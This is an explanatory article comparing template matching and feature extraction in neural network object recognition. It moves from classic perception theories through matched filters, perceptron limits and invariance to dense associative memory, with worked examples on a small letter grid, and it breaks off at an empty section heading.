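# Template matching and feature extraction in neural network object recognition, and how to tell them apart from the weights

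## How template matching and feature extraction differ

Object recognition is the task of naming the object in an image, such as a letter on a page or a car in a photograph. An artificial neural network learns this task from labelled examples by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each element of the network influences the next. It could learn either of two strategies. In template matching, which some writers call pattern matching, the network compares the image with a stored pattern of the whole object. In feature extraction, it first detects parts or properties that several objects can share, such as edges, corners or wheels, and then combines them to decide what the object is. Both strategies can label ordinary pictures correctly, so you can't tell from a high test score which one a network has learned. They give different results when an object appears in an unusual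 place, on its side, or with its parts in the wrong order, and they should also produce different patterns in the weights.

Psychologists and early computer scientists developed template matching and feature extraction decades ago as rival accounts of how people and machines might recognise shapes. Most of their objections to one another's theories apply to neural networks with little change.

### Three theories of shape recognition

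In the textbook chapter *Teaching Computers How to See*, Kreiman describes template matching as the oldest idea about visual recognition. Pinker (1984), in *Visual cognition*, sets out its simplest form. Memory holds a copy of the pattern of light that each shape casts on the retina. The visual system superimposes the incoming image on all the copies at once and picks the best fit, provided the fit exceeds a threshold. One possible measure of fit is the ratio of matching to nonmatching points.

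Template matching is too rigid. A P fits inside the template for an R, so it can be mistaken for an R. A familiar object also stops fitting its own template when it moves closer, tilts, or is partly hidden. Kreiman notes that even a one-pixel shift causes serious problems for a pixel-by-pixel comparison. A separate template for every view would help, but the open teaching text LibreTexts' *Approaches to Pattern Recognition* gives the usual objection that people would then need a nearly infinite number of them.

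Pinker thought this dismissal too quick. He observed that textbooks mostly present template theory as a straw man, and pointed to a 1977 neural model by Arnold Trehub that answers several of the standard complaints. Trehub's model reduces the image to edges before matching. Each template is a single cell that stores a shape in the strengths of its connections to many points on the retina. The templates compete by inhibiting one another, so a partial match loses to a better one. Simple networks centre the input and generate rotated and resized versions of it. Pinker still doubted that templates could handle objects turning in depth, because some surfaces disappear and others come into view, and no simple operation on a flat image can undo that. He also worried about clutter, since a patch of the retina may contain part of a book, the edge of a table and the end of a pencil. Still, Trehub's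 cell is very close to a unit in an artificial network, so the rigidity of the textbook template is a poor reason to assume that networks don't use templates.

Feature theory explains recognition by the properties of an image, without a stored copy of the whole pattern. Its best-known version is *Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959), which proposed a machine that could learn to recognise patterns nobody could fully specify in advance. The machine has four levels of "demons". The lowest level holds the image. Demons on the second level each compute a property of the image, those on the third each weigh the evidence for one pattern, and a single demon at the top picks the pattern with the strongest evidence. Patterns that require the same computation can share a sub-demon. Selfridge also favoured this design because nearly independent modules are easier to modify than parts that all interact in complicated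 ways.

In a feature-based scheme, the stored description of the letter A might give high weights to a horizontal segment, a left-leaning diagonal, a right-leaning diagonal and an upward-pointing acute angle, and low or negative weights to curves. The system has a detector for every feature at every location. It totals the responses for each feature across the image and compares the totals with the stored description. Because the totals ignore location, the system can recognize an A anywhere on the page. Pinker points out that if the description listed only "straight", "curved" and "angle", without direction, the system could also recognize letters rotated in the plane of the image. As biological support for the scheme, LibreTexts cites Hubel and Wiesel's discovery of cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond only to specific features, such as a vertical line.

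The theory has more difficulty with a horse. One could define a horse by its mane, hooves and head, but detecting those is no easier than detecting the horse. Vertical lines and curves are easy to detect, but horses and other objects all have so many of them that Pinker doubted any list of such features would reliably pick out horses from different views. A hierarchy might solve this by combining lines into eyes and eyes into heads, but in 1984 nobody had shown how to build one for complex natural shapes. Pinker also suspected that letters made the theory look better than it was. When the set of shapes is small and fixed, a designer can choose features that exploit whatever minimal contrasts happen to separate them, and adding one new shape may make the whole set of features fail. The same caution applies to small networks that classify ten digits.

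A list of features also leaves out where the features are, so it cannot distinguish an asymmetrical letter from its mirror image, or a word from its anagrams. Kreiman gives the example of a house with its garage on the roof and its chimney on the floor, which has the same parts list as a normal house.

Structural descriptions fix this by recording the relations between parts as well as the parts themselves. Marvin Minsky, Stephen Palmer and Patrick Winston all published versions in 1975, and David Marr and Keith Nishihara developed the approach for solid shapes. The best-known account of the parts is *Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987). Biederman proposed that people divide an object at its deep concavities and match each piece to one of at most 36 simple volumes, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones, which he called geons. Five properties of edges, including symmetry, parallelism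 and whether a line is curved or straight, are enough to tell the geons apart, and these properties mostly stay the same as the viewpoint changes. The same geons can form different objects depending on how they are arranged. For example, a cylinder with an arc attached to its side is a cup, but with the arc across its top it is a pail. Biederman compared geons to phonemes. English builds its entire vocabulary from only about 44 phonemes, and "fur" and "rough" contain the same ones in a different order.

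Such a system handles partial matches easily, since a chair with a missing leg still fits most of its description. But a structural description is a format, and Pinker objected that the format alone does not specify which parts to use or how to derive them from an image. Kreiman adds that the boundary between an object and a part is poorly defined, which matters for anyone inspecting a network.

### Units, layers and filters

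Carrying these ideas over to networks takes a small vocabulary. A unit, or artificial neuron, receives a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, which in the first layer are pixel values. It multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The unit usually also adds a constant, called the bias, which sets how large the sum must be before the unit responds. It then passes the result through an activation function, which commonly outputs the number if it is positive and zero otherwise. A layer is a group of units that work in parallel and send their outputs to the next layer. The layers between the input and the final decision are called hidden layers.

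In a network without hidden layers, each class has a single output unit with one weight for every pixel, so the unit can hold only one pattern spread over the whole image. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams describe such networks as having no internal representation, so they must rely on the coding supplied by the outside world. Their remedy was back-propagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight, including those in hidden layers, would affect the output error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Their paper *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986) says that the method differs from earlier, simpler ones in its ability to create useful new features. Hidden layers make feature extraction possible but don't guarantee it, since a hidden unit can hold a template too.

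The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect it. Kreiman writes that in models of vision with many layers, units higher up typically have larger receptive fields, respond to more complex patterns and tolerate more change in those patterns. Many image networks achieve this through convolution, which applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image and produces a map with one response for each position. If the object moves one column to the right, the strong response on the map does too (edges of the image aside). This is called equivariance, meaning that the response changes in step with the object's pose (its position, orientation and size). Pooling then replaces a neighbourhood of responses with a single number, often the largest. If pooling covers the whole map, the output is the same wherever the object is. This is called invariance,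 and it discards the information about position.

A piece of geometry links the weighted sum to templates. Define the length of a list of numbers as the square root of the sum of their squares. Then

s = |w| |x| cos θ

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the weights and the input, and θ is the angle between them. The cosine is never more than 1, and it reaches 1 only when the input is a positive multiple of the weights. So among all inputs of one fixed length, the sum is largest for the input that has exactly the shape of the weights. In this sense every unit matches some pattern, a detector for short edges as much as a unit for whole faces. Pinker called feature detectors "mini-templates" for much the same reason, and some researchers extend the thought to entire deep networks. If the fact that a unit matches a pattern were the test, then, all networks would pass as template matchers. The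 useful differences lie in what the pattern covers and how the network uses the match.

### A letter T on a small grid

In a five-by-five grid where each pixel is 0 or 1, a T can be drawn with a bar across columns 2 to 4 of row 2 and a stem in rows 3 and 4 of column 3. A template unit for this T has weight 1 on the T's five pixels and 0 on the other twenty, so it scores 5 on the T. If the T moves one column to the right, only two of its pixels still fall on the template, and the score drops to 2. The score is also 2 if the original T is rotated 90 degrees about the centre of the grid.

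A plus sign in the middle of the grid scores 3. The template therefore prefers a different symbol to its own letter one column over, and no threshold can admit the moved T while keeping out the plus. (The condition about fixed length matters here too. A completely white grid scores 5, the same as the T, simply because it has more light in it. Negative weights around the letter would cure that.)

The feature version uses two filters. One has three weights of 1 in a row and detects horizontal bars, and the other has three in a column and detects vertical bars. The T contains both kinds of bar, because its stem and the middle of its horizontal bar make a vertical run of three. Each filter slides over the grid, and pooling keeps its largest response.

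| Shape (five pixels each) | Whole-T template | Horizontal bar, largest response | Vertical bar, largest response | Unit that reads the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| T, one column to the right | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| T, turned 90 degrees clockwise | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Plus sign | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| L | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The two bar detectors still work after both changes that made the template fail. When the T moves, their responses move with it and the maxima stay at 3. When the T turns, the vertical detector responds to what was the horizontal bar, and vice versa. But the detectors also give 3 and 3 for the plus and the L, so their maxima can't distinguish those shapes from the T, which is a simple case of the anagram problem.

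The last column shows the response of a unit in the next layer that takes the response maps before pooling as input. At every position, it adds the horizontal response at one pixel to the vertical response at the pixel directly below, and it keeps the largest total. A threshold between 5 and 6 now accepts the T in both upright positions and rejects the other shapes, including the turned T, because the unit combines responses in only one direction. To accept the turned T as well, the network needs another unit for "directly to the right", or some other way of handling rotation.

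Multiplying this unit's weights through to the pixels produces a T again, with a 2 where the bars meet. For this one letter, the feature system therefore computes nearly what a T-shaped template would compute if it slid across the grid. A sliding template also scores 5 on the moved T, so tolerance to shifts doesn't prove that a system extracts features. The final unit's weights, traced back to the image, aren't enough to distinguish the two methods either, so one has to look at the rest of the system as well.

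### Four measurable differences

Template matching and feature extraction differ in how much of the object a unit's weights cover. The T template covers all five pixels, while each bar detector covers three. In a deep network, measuring this coverage requires tracing the weights back to the image, because the receptive field gives only an upper limit. A unit whose receptive field covers a whole car may still respond only to a wheel.

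The number of classes that share a unit is often more revealing. Suppose the task is to tell T, L and plus apart. A template system stores three patterns, one for each class, while a feature system uses the same two bar detectors for all three. To add another symbol made of the same bars, the template system needs another full pattern, but the feature system only needs to combine its existing detectors' responses in a new way.

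The two systems also differ in how many units must work together to recognise one object. One template unit can recognise the T by itself, while the feature system needs both bar detectors and the unit that joins them. Researchers can test this by ablation, switching off a unit and seeing what the network loses. Ablating the T template should stop the network from recognising the T without affecting the L or the plus. Ablating the vertical-bar detector should impair recognition of all three.

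Sensitivity to the arrangement of parts groups the methods differently. A template depends on arrangement because each weight belongs to a particular pixel. A structural description also uses arrangement, as does the unit in the last column of the table, but a plain feature list ignores it. If scrambling an object's parts changes a network's response, that is evidence against a plain feature list, but the network could still be using a template or a structural description.

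All four quantities vary by degree, and a network may well score like a template system on one and like a feature system on another. For example, it could store a full template for each pose of a cup but build those templates from edge detectors that every other class also uses. Reporting the four measurements for such a network, layer by layer if necessary, is more informative than asking which strategy it "really" uses.

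### Two distinctions that look similar

Templates are only loosely connected with memorising, and features with generalising, though people often equate them. A template can be a prototype, which blends many examples rather than copying one. Suppose the training images are a T with one extra pixel at the foot of the stem and another T with one extra pixel at the left end of the bar. Their average has weight 1 on the five common pixels and ½ on each of the extras. It scores 5.5 on either training image and 6 on a T with both extras, which was not in the training set. Similarly, in an experiment that LibreTexts describes, people saw a series of patterns related to a prototype, but never the prototype itself, and later identified the prototype as a pattern they had seen before. Conversely, a network with good part detectors can memorise if its later layers learn the particular combination of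 parts in each training picture. Success on new images is therefore weak evidence for feature extraction, at least when the new images show objects in familiar poses.

People also confuse the difference between template matching and feature extraction with the difference between global and local shape. David Navon showed people large Hs and Ss made up of small Hs or Ss. They named the large letter faster than the small ones, and just as fast whichever small letters it was made of. When they had to name the small letters, they were faster if the large letter matched. The result concerns the scale at which people take in shape first, and either strategy could produce it. A viewer could recognise the large H by matching a stored outline of the whole letter, or by detecting two long verticals and a crossbar in the right relation. A pixel template for a large H made of small Ss has weights on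 every curve of every small S, so it covers the whole object but is also extremely sensitive to local detail.

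## What theory says position and orientation cost each strategy

If every object appears in the same place, at the same size and the right way up, template matching is hard to improve on. Radar engineers met this problem when a receiver had to decide whether a pulse of known shape was present in noise. The best linear detector, called a matched filter, correlates the incoming signal with a copy of the pulse. When an object's position, size or orientation varies, each new pose is another pattern to match, and most of the theory concerns ways to avoid handling every pose separately.

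### An object in one pose

Suppose the image is x = s + z, where s is a known pattern and z is white noise, which has the same strength σ² at every pixel and no correlation between pixels. A unit with weights w outputs w·s from the pattern and w·z from the noise. The noise part has variance σ²|w|², so the ratio of signal power to noise power is

(w·s)² / (σ²|w|²) = |s|² cos²θ / σ²

where θ is again the angle between the weights and the pattern, so the ratio peaks when the two have the same shape. For the five-pixel T, the peak is 5/σ². A horizontal-bar detector in the right place reaches only 3/σ², because it ignores most of the stem. Adding the vertical-bar detector's output raises the ratio to 4.5/σ². It stays below 5 because the sum counts the pixel where the bars meet twice.

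If the noise is also Gaussian, no detector does better than the matched filter, even a nonlinear one. Yan, Avagyan and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks*. The best possible test uses the ratio of the image's probability with the object present to its probability with noise alone. That ratio equals exp((s·x − |s|²/2)/σ²), which rises with s·x, so a threshold on the correlation s·x produces the same decisions. For several objects, a bank of matched filters is the optimal classifier when the patterns are fixed and the noise is white and Gaussian, as *Mad Max* (2018) notes.

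So when each class is one fixed pattern in one pose, a network gains no accuracy by learning parts. Its weights still may not look like the objects. The best weights for separating a T from an L in the same three-by-three block are the T minus the L. The two letters share two pixels, which get weight 0, leaving three positive and three negative weights that resemble neither letter. Correlated noise changes the weights further, because the best weights are then the pattern multiplied by the inverse of the noise's correlation matrix. The result also assumes that each class is a single pattern, which is not true of handwritten sevens.

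### Counting the poses

An unknown pose doesn't by itself make templates statistically inferior. When an object may appear in any of k poses with equal probability, the best test averages the expression above over the k poses, and each term still contains a template of the whole object. The common shortcut takes the largest correlation instead. Yan and colleagues show that this loses some accuracy even when the template bank contains every possible signal. They also show that a template bank followed by a maximum is already a neural network, and that further training improves it. On synthetic signals added to real data from LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, their trained networks beat matched filtering at false-alarm rates above 0.005%.

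The argument for detecting parts is that it takes fewer detectors than matching whole objects. An object that fills a three-by-three block has nine possible positions in a five-by-five grid. If it looks different in each of the four right-angle orientations, it needs 36 templates, and ten such objects need 360. A three-pixel horizontal bar fits in 15 places on the grid, as does a vertical one, so 30 detectors cover every bar in any object built from these bars.

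Convolution reduces the number of filters each strategy needs. *Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified* (2021) notes that finding any of K features takes K sliding matched filters. Two sliding filters are therefore enough for all the bars, and ten objects in four orientations need only 40 sliding whole-object templates.

| Units for ten objects | Separate weights at each position | Convolution |
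|---|---|---|
| Whole-object templates | 360 | 40 |
| Bar detectors | 30 | 2 |
| Units that combine bars, if each accepts one pose | 360 | 40 |

Without the last row, the system has only the pooled bar responses, which failed to separate the T from the L. The same confusion extends to 81 different images, because one full horizontal bar and one full vertical bar fit in a three-by-three block in exactly nine ways (four Ts in different orientations, four Ls and one plus), and each arrangement can appear in nine positions. A later stage must therefore detect how the bars are arranged. If it has a separate unit for each pose, the feature system has as many units at the top as the template system, but each unit is smaller. A T template needs at least five weights, while a unit that takes input from two bar maps needs two. The saving in weights grows when objects are large and share many parts,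 and it is small for tiny letters.

### What pooled features can compute

The T–L confusion is an instance of a theorem from the 1960s about the perceptron. A perceptron applies a set of yes-or-no tests to the image, multiplies each result by a weight, and compares the total with a threshold. The number of pixels each test may read limits what the perceptron can recognize. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) defined the order of a property as the smallest k for which a perceptron can detect the property using tests that each read at most k pixels.

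Minsky and Papert's group invariance theorem has three conditions. The shifts must form a finite group of rearrangements of the pixels, which they ensured by letting the grid wrap around, so that a shape leaving on the right re-enters on the left. The set of tests must be closed under shifts, meaning that a test available at one position is available at every position. The perceptron must also give the same answer for every shifted version of a figure. Under these conditions, the perceptron's weights can be replaced with a set that produces the same decisions and gives every shifted copy of a test the same weight.

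The proof adds up inequalities. If a figure passes, all its shifted copies pass too, and each gives an inequality stating that a certain weighted sum is positive. Adding them produces another positive sum. In that sum, each test has collected the weights of all its shifted copies, so the copies end up with equal totals. The same argument covers the figures that fail. The whole decision then has the form

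β₁N₁ + β₂N₂ + … > 0

where N₁ is the number of places at which the first type of test succeeds, N₂ the number for the second type, and so on, with a constant test standing in for the threshold. A perceptron that ignores position can do nothing but count features.

With tests on single pixels, the perceptron can only count lit pixels. That count can separate large figures from small ones, but not the T, the L and the plus, which all have five pixels. Counting three-pixel bars doesn't separate them either. For tests on pairs of pixels, each type of test corresponds to one displacement, such as "two down and two to the right". The L contains one such pair, its two free ends, and the T contains none, so counting these pairs separates the letters. Pairs can't separate an upright T from an upside-down one, because a half-turn only swaps the two pixels in every pair. Separating those two requires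 tests on three pixels, such as the two ends of the bar and the foot of the stem.

Local detail is enough to determine some global properties of a figure, but not all. Tests on three pixels at a time are enough for convexity, because a figure is convex if no two of its points have a midpoint outside it. Tests that each cover only a small disc of the image are not enough for connectedness. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) shows this with four long figures and a machine that adds up its weighted test results and accepts a figure as connected if the total exceeds a threshold. The first figure is disconnected. Changing either its left end or its right end makes it connected, but changing both leaves it disconnected. If the machine classifies the first three figures correctly, each single change must raise the total above the threshold. No test covers both ends, so the two changes together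 raise the total by the sum of both amounts, and the machine wrongly accepts the fourth figure.

The theorem guarantees only that equal weights would work. A trained perceptron can compute the same function with unequal weights, so uneven weights don't show that a machine depends on position. The theorem also covers only the final layer of weights. Minsky and Papert examined a two-layer machine, built by A. Gamba, in which each hidden unit takes its own weighted sum of all the pixels. They found no way to extend the averaging argument to the hidden weights. They also pointed out that this machine can recognise any finite class of figures by storing one mask for each figure. A hidden layer therefore removes the restriction to counts and allows one template per pose, with the full requirements listed in the table.

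Counting features can also identify objects well when the features record some local arrangement. *SEEMORE* (Mel, 1995) describes a system that reduces an image to 102 numbers. Each sums the responses of one kind of detector over the whole image and, for shape features such as right-angled corners, over orientations as well. The system had between 12 and 36 training views of each of 100 objects and chose the nearest stored view. It named 96.7% of 600 new views correctly, where guessing would give 1%. Mel compares the shape features to a code for words that records only short runs of neighbouring sounds but is usually enough to identify the whole word. However, the objects were already cut out from their backgrounds, and the system relied heavily on colour. The 23 colour features alone reached 87.3%, against 79.7% for the 79 shape features.

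### Templates that cover many poses

Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch asked in 1947 how a network of neurons could recognise a shape or a musical chord despite changes of size, place or key. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) describes their two answers in modern notation. One is to transform the input into a standard form before recognising it. The other is to compute a feature φ for every transformed version of the input and average the results:

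Φ(x) = (1/|G|) Σ φ(g·x)

Here G is the set of transformations, |G| is its size, and g·x is the image x after transformation g. Turning or shifting the image only reorders the terms, so the average stays the same.

*A Bayesian Approach to Invariant Deep Neural Networks* (2021) shows how to make a single neuron invariant by averaging its weights over a group, such as the four right-angle rotations. Averaging the T template this way gives a weight of 1 to the centre of the block and ½ to each of the eight pixels around it. The averaged template scores 3 on a T in any of the four orientations, but also 3 on the plus and 2.5 on the L. If the network instead keeps four separate templates and takes the largest response, it scores 5 on every T and at most 3 on the plus or the L. A network must therefore match first and pool afterwards, because combining several poses of an object in one linear unit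 loses most of the shape.

Interpolation offers a way to store fewer views than there are poses. Poggio and Edelman (1990), in *A network that learns to recognize three-dimensional objects*, used a network that computes

f(x) = c₁G(|x − t₁|) + c₂G(|x − t₂|) + …

Each t is a stored view, G is a function of the distance between the input and that view, and the coefficients c are learned. The network learns to turn any view of its object into one standard view, so its output for an intermediate view blends its outputs for the neighbouring stored views. This answers the old objection that templates would have to cover every possible angle, at least for smooth changes of viewpoint.

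But the network's input was a list of coordinates for an object's corners, always in the same order. An earlier process had to find the corners and match them up, which is a form of feature extraction. Raw pixel values don't change as smoothly as coordinates when an object moves. The squared distance between the T and the same T one column over is 6, but between the T and a plus in the same place it is only 4. A network that interpolated between nearby images would therefore blend the T with the plus instead of the shifted T.

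Anselmi, Leibo, Rosasco and colleagues, among them Poggio, developed the pooling idea further in *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations* (2016). Their method stores a template t together with its transformed versions, for example a pattern in every position. It relies on the identity

(g·x)·t = x·(g⁻¹·t)

which holds for shifts and rotations that only rearrange pixels. It makes no difference to the result whether one transforms the image or applies the opposite transformation to the template. When the object moves, the list of its correlations with the stored versions is merely reordered, so any summary that ignores the order, such as an average, a maximum or a histogram, is invariant.

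A system can recognise a new object using templates of other patterns. If it has stored views of those patterns as they move around, it can recognise the new object in every position after a single example. The units that store these views may be templates in coverage, but many classes share them, which is a mark of feature extraction. The invariance is exact only if the transformations form a group and the system has stored all of them. Rotation in depth doesn't meet that condition, because a flat image doesn't contain the surfaces that are about to appear. The invariance is then only approximate, and it requires the stored objects to change in much the same way as the new one, as different faces do.

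Invariance is also useless if it makes different objects look alike, and avoiding this is only guaranteed with a rich enough set of templates. Bars alone are not enough. The T, the L and the plus each have one row with three lit pixels and two rows with one, and likewise for their columns. On a grid that wraps around, even the full histogram of bar responses is therefore the same for all three shapes.

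### Giving every part a pose

Geoffrey Hinton has argued since the 1980s that the network should instead keep and use the pose of each part, meaning its position, size and orientation. His reasoning is that the relation between a rigid object and its parts doesn't change with the viewpoint, so one fixed calculation can predict the whole object's pose from the pose of a part. When the predictions from several parts agree, the object is present.

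In the small grid, the centre of a T is one pixel below the middle of its horizontal bar and at the middle of its vertical bar, so both bars give the same centre wherever the T is on the grid. The centre of an L is one pixel above its horizontal bar and one pixel to the right of its vertical bar. If the network applies the L's rule to the bars of a T, the two predicted centres differ, so it can reject the L without a stored picture of either letter.

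The calculation stays simple when objects turn and change size. Write a part's size r and angle α as u = r cos α and v = r sin α. If the object's centre lies at (a, b) in the part's own coordinates, then a part at (x, y) predicts a centre at

(x + au − bv, y + bu + av)

This is a weighted sum of the four pose numbers, so one layer of weights can compute it, and the same weights work in every pose. In *Discovering Viewpoint-Invariant Relationships That Characterize Objects*, Zemel and Hinton (1990) trained such a network without giving it the correct poses. Each half of the network received the pose of one part of a letter y, either the curve at the top or the long stroke, and the two halves learned to produce matching sets of four numbers. They needed no hidden layer because the relation is linear. After training, their outputs differed when the parts were in the wrong relation. Two competing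 networks also learned to sort images of g and y by shape. One won on 498 of the images of one letter and none of the other, although Zemel and Hinton had to start each network on a different letter.

This scheme needs the fewest units, since the number of part-to-whole calculations depends on the number of parts and objects, not the number of poses. The difficulty shifts to the part detectors, which must output accurate poses. In the experiments with letters, a separate program supplied these poses. A plain bar is also a poor part because it looks the same after a half-turn, so it can't show which way is up.

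Hinton later revived the idea in capsules, groups of units that represent both the presence and the pose of a part, and in 2021 he proposed GLOM, an architecture for whole hierarchies of parts. It has been difficult to make networks learn all this from ordinary images. Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*, still call a working GLOM elusive and report no quantitative results for their own version. Nothing in ordinary training requires a standard network to adopt such a scheme, so it is more a possibility to look for in the weights than a prediction.

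### How many examples each strategy needs

Besides units, a network needs examples from which to learn its templates or parts, and theory about this learning gives a reason to learn parts that is unrelated to pose. Cagnetta, Petrini, Wyart and colleagues (2024) analysed an artificial task called the random hierarchy model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. Each class label expands into a short string of symbols, each of those expands into a string of lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. Every symbol has m interchangeable expansions, all of length s. The network receives only the bottom string, whose length is sᴸ, and has to predict the class.

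With eight classes, three levels and four possible two-symbol expansions per symbol, each input has eight symbols. The three levels involve one, two and four choices, so each class has 4⁷ = 16,384 inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that a deep convolutional network needs a number of training examples proportional to the number of classes times mᴸ, where m is the number of expansions per symbol and L is the number of levels. Here that product is 8 × 4³ = 512. Adding a level raises it to 2,048, while the number of possible inputs rises from about 131,000 to 8.6 billion, so storing whole patterns would be impractical for much larger versions of the task. The number of examples a shallow network needs grows exponentially with the length of the input.

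Deep networks can do this because interchangeable expansions have the same statistical relation to the class label. With enough examples to distinguish this relation from chance, the network can respond to all the expansions of a symbol in the same way, which leaves a simpler problem for the next layer. The hidden layers become insensitive to swapping one expansion for another at about this training-set size.

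This qualifies the matched-filter result. A class with many interchangeable parts strongly favors learning the parts, even if the object never moves. However, the model assumes much of the structure that makes learning parts useful: its rules are random, no string belongs to two different symbols, and every part occupies the same slot. Images of real objects are less tidy, and the result doesn't cover parts that shift or turn.

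In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) ask whether a network that sees some objects in every orientation will recognise other objects in orientations it never saw them in. Some classes appear in training under all the transformations of a group, such as a full set of rotations, and others under only some of them. The theory covers networks with infinitely wide layers. Such a network behaves like a kernel machine, which labels a new image by comparing it with the training images, using a similarity measure that the architecture fixes in advance.

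Perin and Deny found that these networks recognise a missing pose only when local structure prevails, which roughly means that the pose must be close enough to the same object's training poses, relative to its distance from the other class. Training on every rotation of a second object doesn't teach the network rotation in general. On the small grid, suppose training includes the plus in all nine positions and the T in eight. In the ninth position, the T shares three pixels with the plus in the same place but at most two with any T from the training set, so its nearest neighbour by pixel overlap is a plus. A learner that relies on this similarity starts at a disadvantage, although its actual prediction depends on all the training images.

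An architecture with the symmetry built in avoids the problem. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (2021) notes that the standard way to build one is to tie weights together, as a convolution does for shifts. An ordinary convolution doesn't tie a filter to its rotated copies. The main weakness of the kernel theory is that it describes infinitely wide networks whose internal features don't change during training, so they can't discover new part detectors. But Perin and Deny found the same failures in ordinary finite networks trained on rotated handwritten digits, which suggests that learning features doesn't fix generalisation on that task, though it might with other data or training methods.

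### Predictions about the weights

For objects in a fixed pose, the theory allows but doesn't require weights that cover the whole object, with strong differences between similar classes and little sharing. Two bar detectors whose outputs feed one unit came within 10% of the matched filter's signal-to-noise ratio, and training might produce either arrangement. Templates are most likely when each class varies little and the network has enough hidden units to hold one pattern per class. If classes contain many interchangeable parts, or hidden units are scarce, there should be pressure to share features even when the objects don't move.

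When position varies, a network without convolution can store a separate whole-object template for each position if it has enough hidden units. Once object–position pairs outnumber the hidden units, the network should instead learn short patterns that serve several classes, with copies of each pattern at different places. A network with no hidden layer whose output must not depend on position gains nothing from unequal weights, and can respond only to the total amount of light. Varied position is a much weaker test for a convolutional network, because a filter as large as the object can slide across the image as a complete template. Only filters smaller than the object force the first layer to detect pieces.

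Varied orientation should leave clearer traces in the weights than varied position, because ordinary convolution doesn't supply rotated copies of a detector. A network that uses templates should contain several rotated versions of the whole object, and ablating one should damage recognition of one object near one orientation. A network that uses features should contain edge or bar detectors at several orientations, each of which matters to many objects. The next layer's weights should then keep the same arrangement when an object turns, so the connections for a turned T should match those for an upright T with every detector replaced by its rotated copy. If the kernel theory carries over to finite networks, those copies should be missing or poorly connected for any object that appeared in only a few orientations during training. Training networks on controlled poses would test this directly.

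## Experiments that shift a network from shared features to stored templates

Before using a measurement to infer a network's strategy, researchers should test it on networks whose strategy they already know. In a few families of networks, changing one setting shifts the network from features that several classes share to stored templates of whole objects, and a useful measurement should change with that setting. The clearest case is dense associative memory, where the setting is a power, n. *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) trained such networks on handwritten digits, raising n from 2 to 30.

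### From an associative memory to a classifier

An associative memory stores patterns and recovers a complete one from a partial or damaged copy. In the standard version, which John Hopfield described in 1982, each of N units has the value +1 or −1, and the network stores K patterns called memories. Every combination of unit values has an energy. The network flips one unit at a time, only when the flip lowers the energy, and stops when no single flip would lower it. Ideally, it stops at the memory most like the starting state.

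Krotov and Hopfield write the energy as

E = −[F(ξ₁·σ) + F(ξ₂·σ) + … + F(ξ_K·σ)]

where σ is the list of unit values and each ξ is a memory. The product ξ·σ is a match score of the kind a template gives an image. It equals N when the state is identical to the memory, and it is small compared with N when the two are unrelated. Choosing F(x) = x² gives the standard model, apart from a constant factor.

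The square of the match between the network's state and a memory grows too slowly for the network to store many memories. Small accidental matches with the wrong memories add up and can flip units the wrong way. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) gives the limit as about 0.138 random patterns per unit. Even below that limit, the network can settle into a mixture, such as the state in which each unit takes the majority value of three memories.

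Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a rectified power, so that F(x) = xⁿ when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number of memories a network of N units can hold then grows roughly as Nⁿ⁻¹. For 100 units, their formula gives about 11 error-free memories at n = 2, 360 at n = 3 and 7,240 at n = 4. They tested this by storing 2,000 random memories in 100 units. Networks with n = 2 or 3 failed to recover the memories, but from n = 5 upwards all 10,000 random starting states ended at a stored memory.

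The classifier version of the network joins each image and its label into one pattern. A memory then has 784 pixel values, for a 28-by-28 image, and ten label values, one for each digit. The network receives the pixels and fills in the missing label, as it would fill in any other missing part of a pattern. It does so in a single update.

Whether a label unit should be on depends on which choice gives the lower energy. For each memory, that means comparing F at two nearly equal match scores, one with the label unit on and one with it off. The scores are nearly equal because one label value counts for little beside 784 pixels. The difference is therefore close to the slope of F at the match score, multiplied by the memory's value for that label. Adding this up over all memories gives the output for class α:

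c_α = g[ξ₁α f(ξ₁·v) + ξ₂α f(ξ₂·v) + …], with f = F′

Here v is the image, ξ₁α is the first memory's label value for class α, F′ is the slope of F, and g maps the total to a value between −1 and 1. This is the formula for an ordinary network with one hidden layer and activation function f. Each memory is one hidden unit, with its pixel values as incoming weights and its label values as outgoing weights.

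For inputs above zero, the activation function is the slope of xⁿ, which is nxⁿ⁻¹. At n = 2 this is a straight line, which gives the rectified linear unit (ReLU) that most image networks use. At n = 3 it is half a parabola, and raising n further makes it steeper.

### Why a high power lets one memory dominate

On the small grid, a T-shaped template scores 5 on a T and a plus-shaped template scores 3. With a ReLU, the plus-shaped unit's output is 60% of the T-shaped unit's, so it still affects the result substantially. At n = 30, the units raise their scores to the 29th power, and the plus-shaped unit's output falls below one millionth of the other's. The table compares a weaker memory's response with the best one's at the four powers for which Krotov and Hopfield display memories.

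| Weaker memory's match score, relative to the best | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 20 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 0.006% | less than 0.0001% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 38% | 23% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 83% | 75% |

The value of n changes what each memory has to store after training. When n is small, many memories contribute to every decision, so information about a digit can be spread across them and none has to resemble the digit. When n is large, the best-matching memory determines the decision almost alone, so it has to contain all the information the network needs to recognize that digit. Krotov and Hopfield call the first regime feature-matching and the second the prototype regime.

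### Counting votes and contributors

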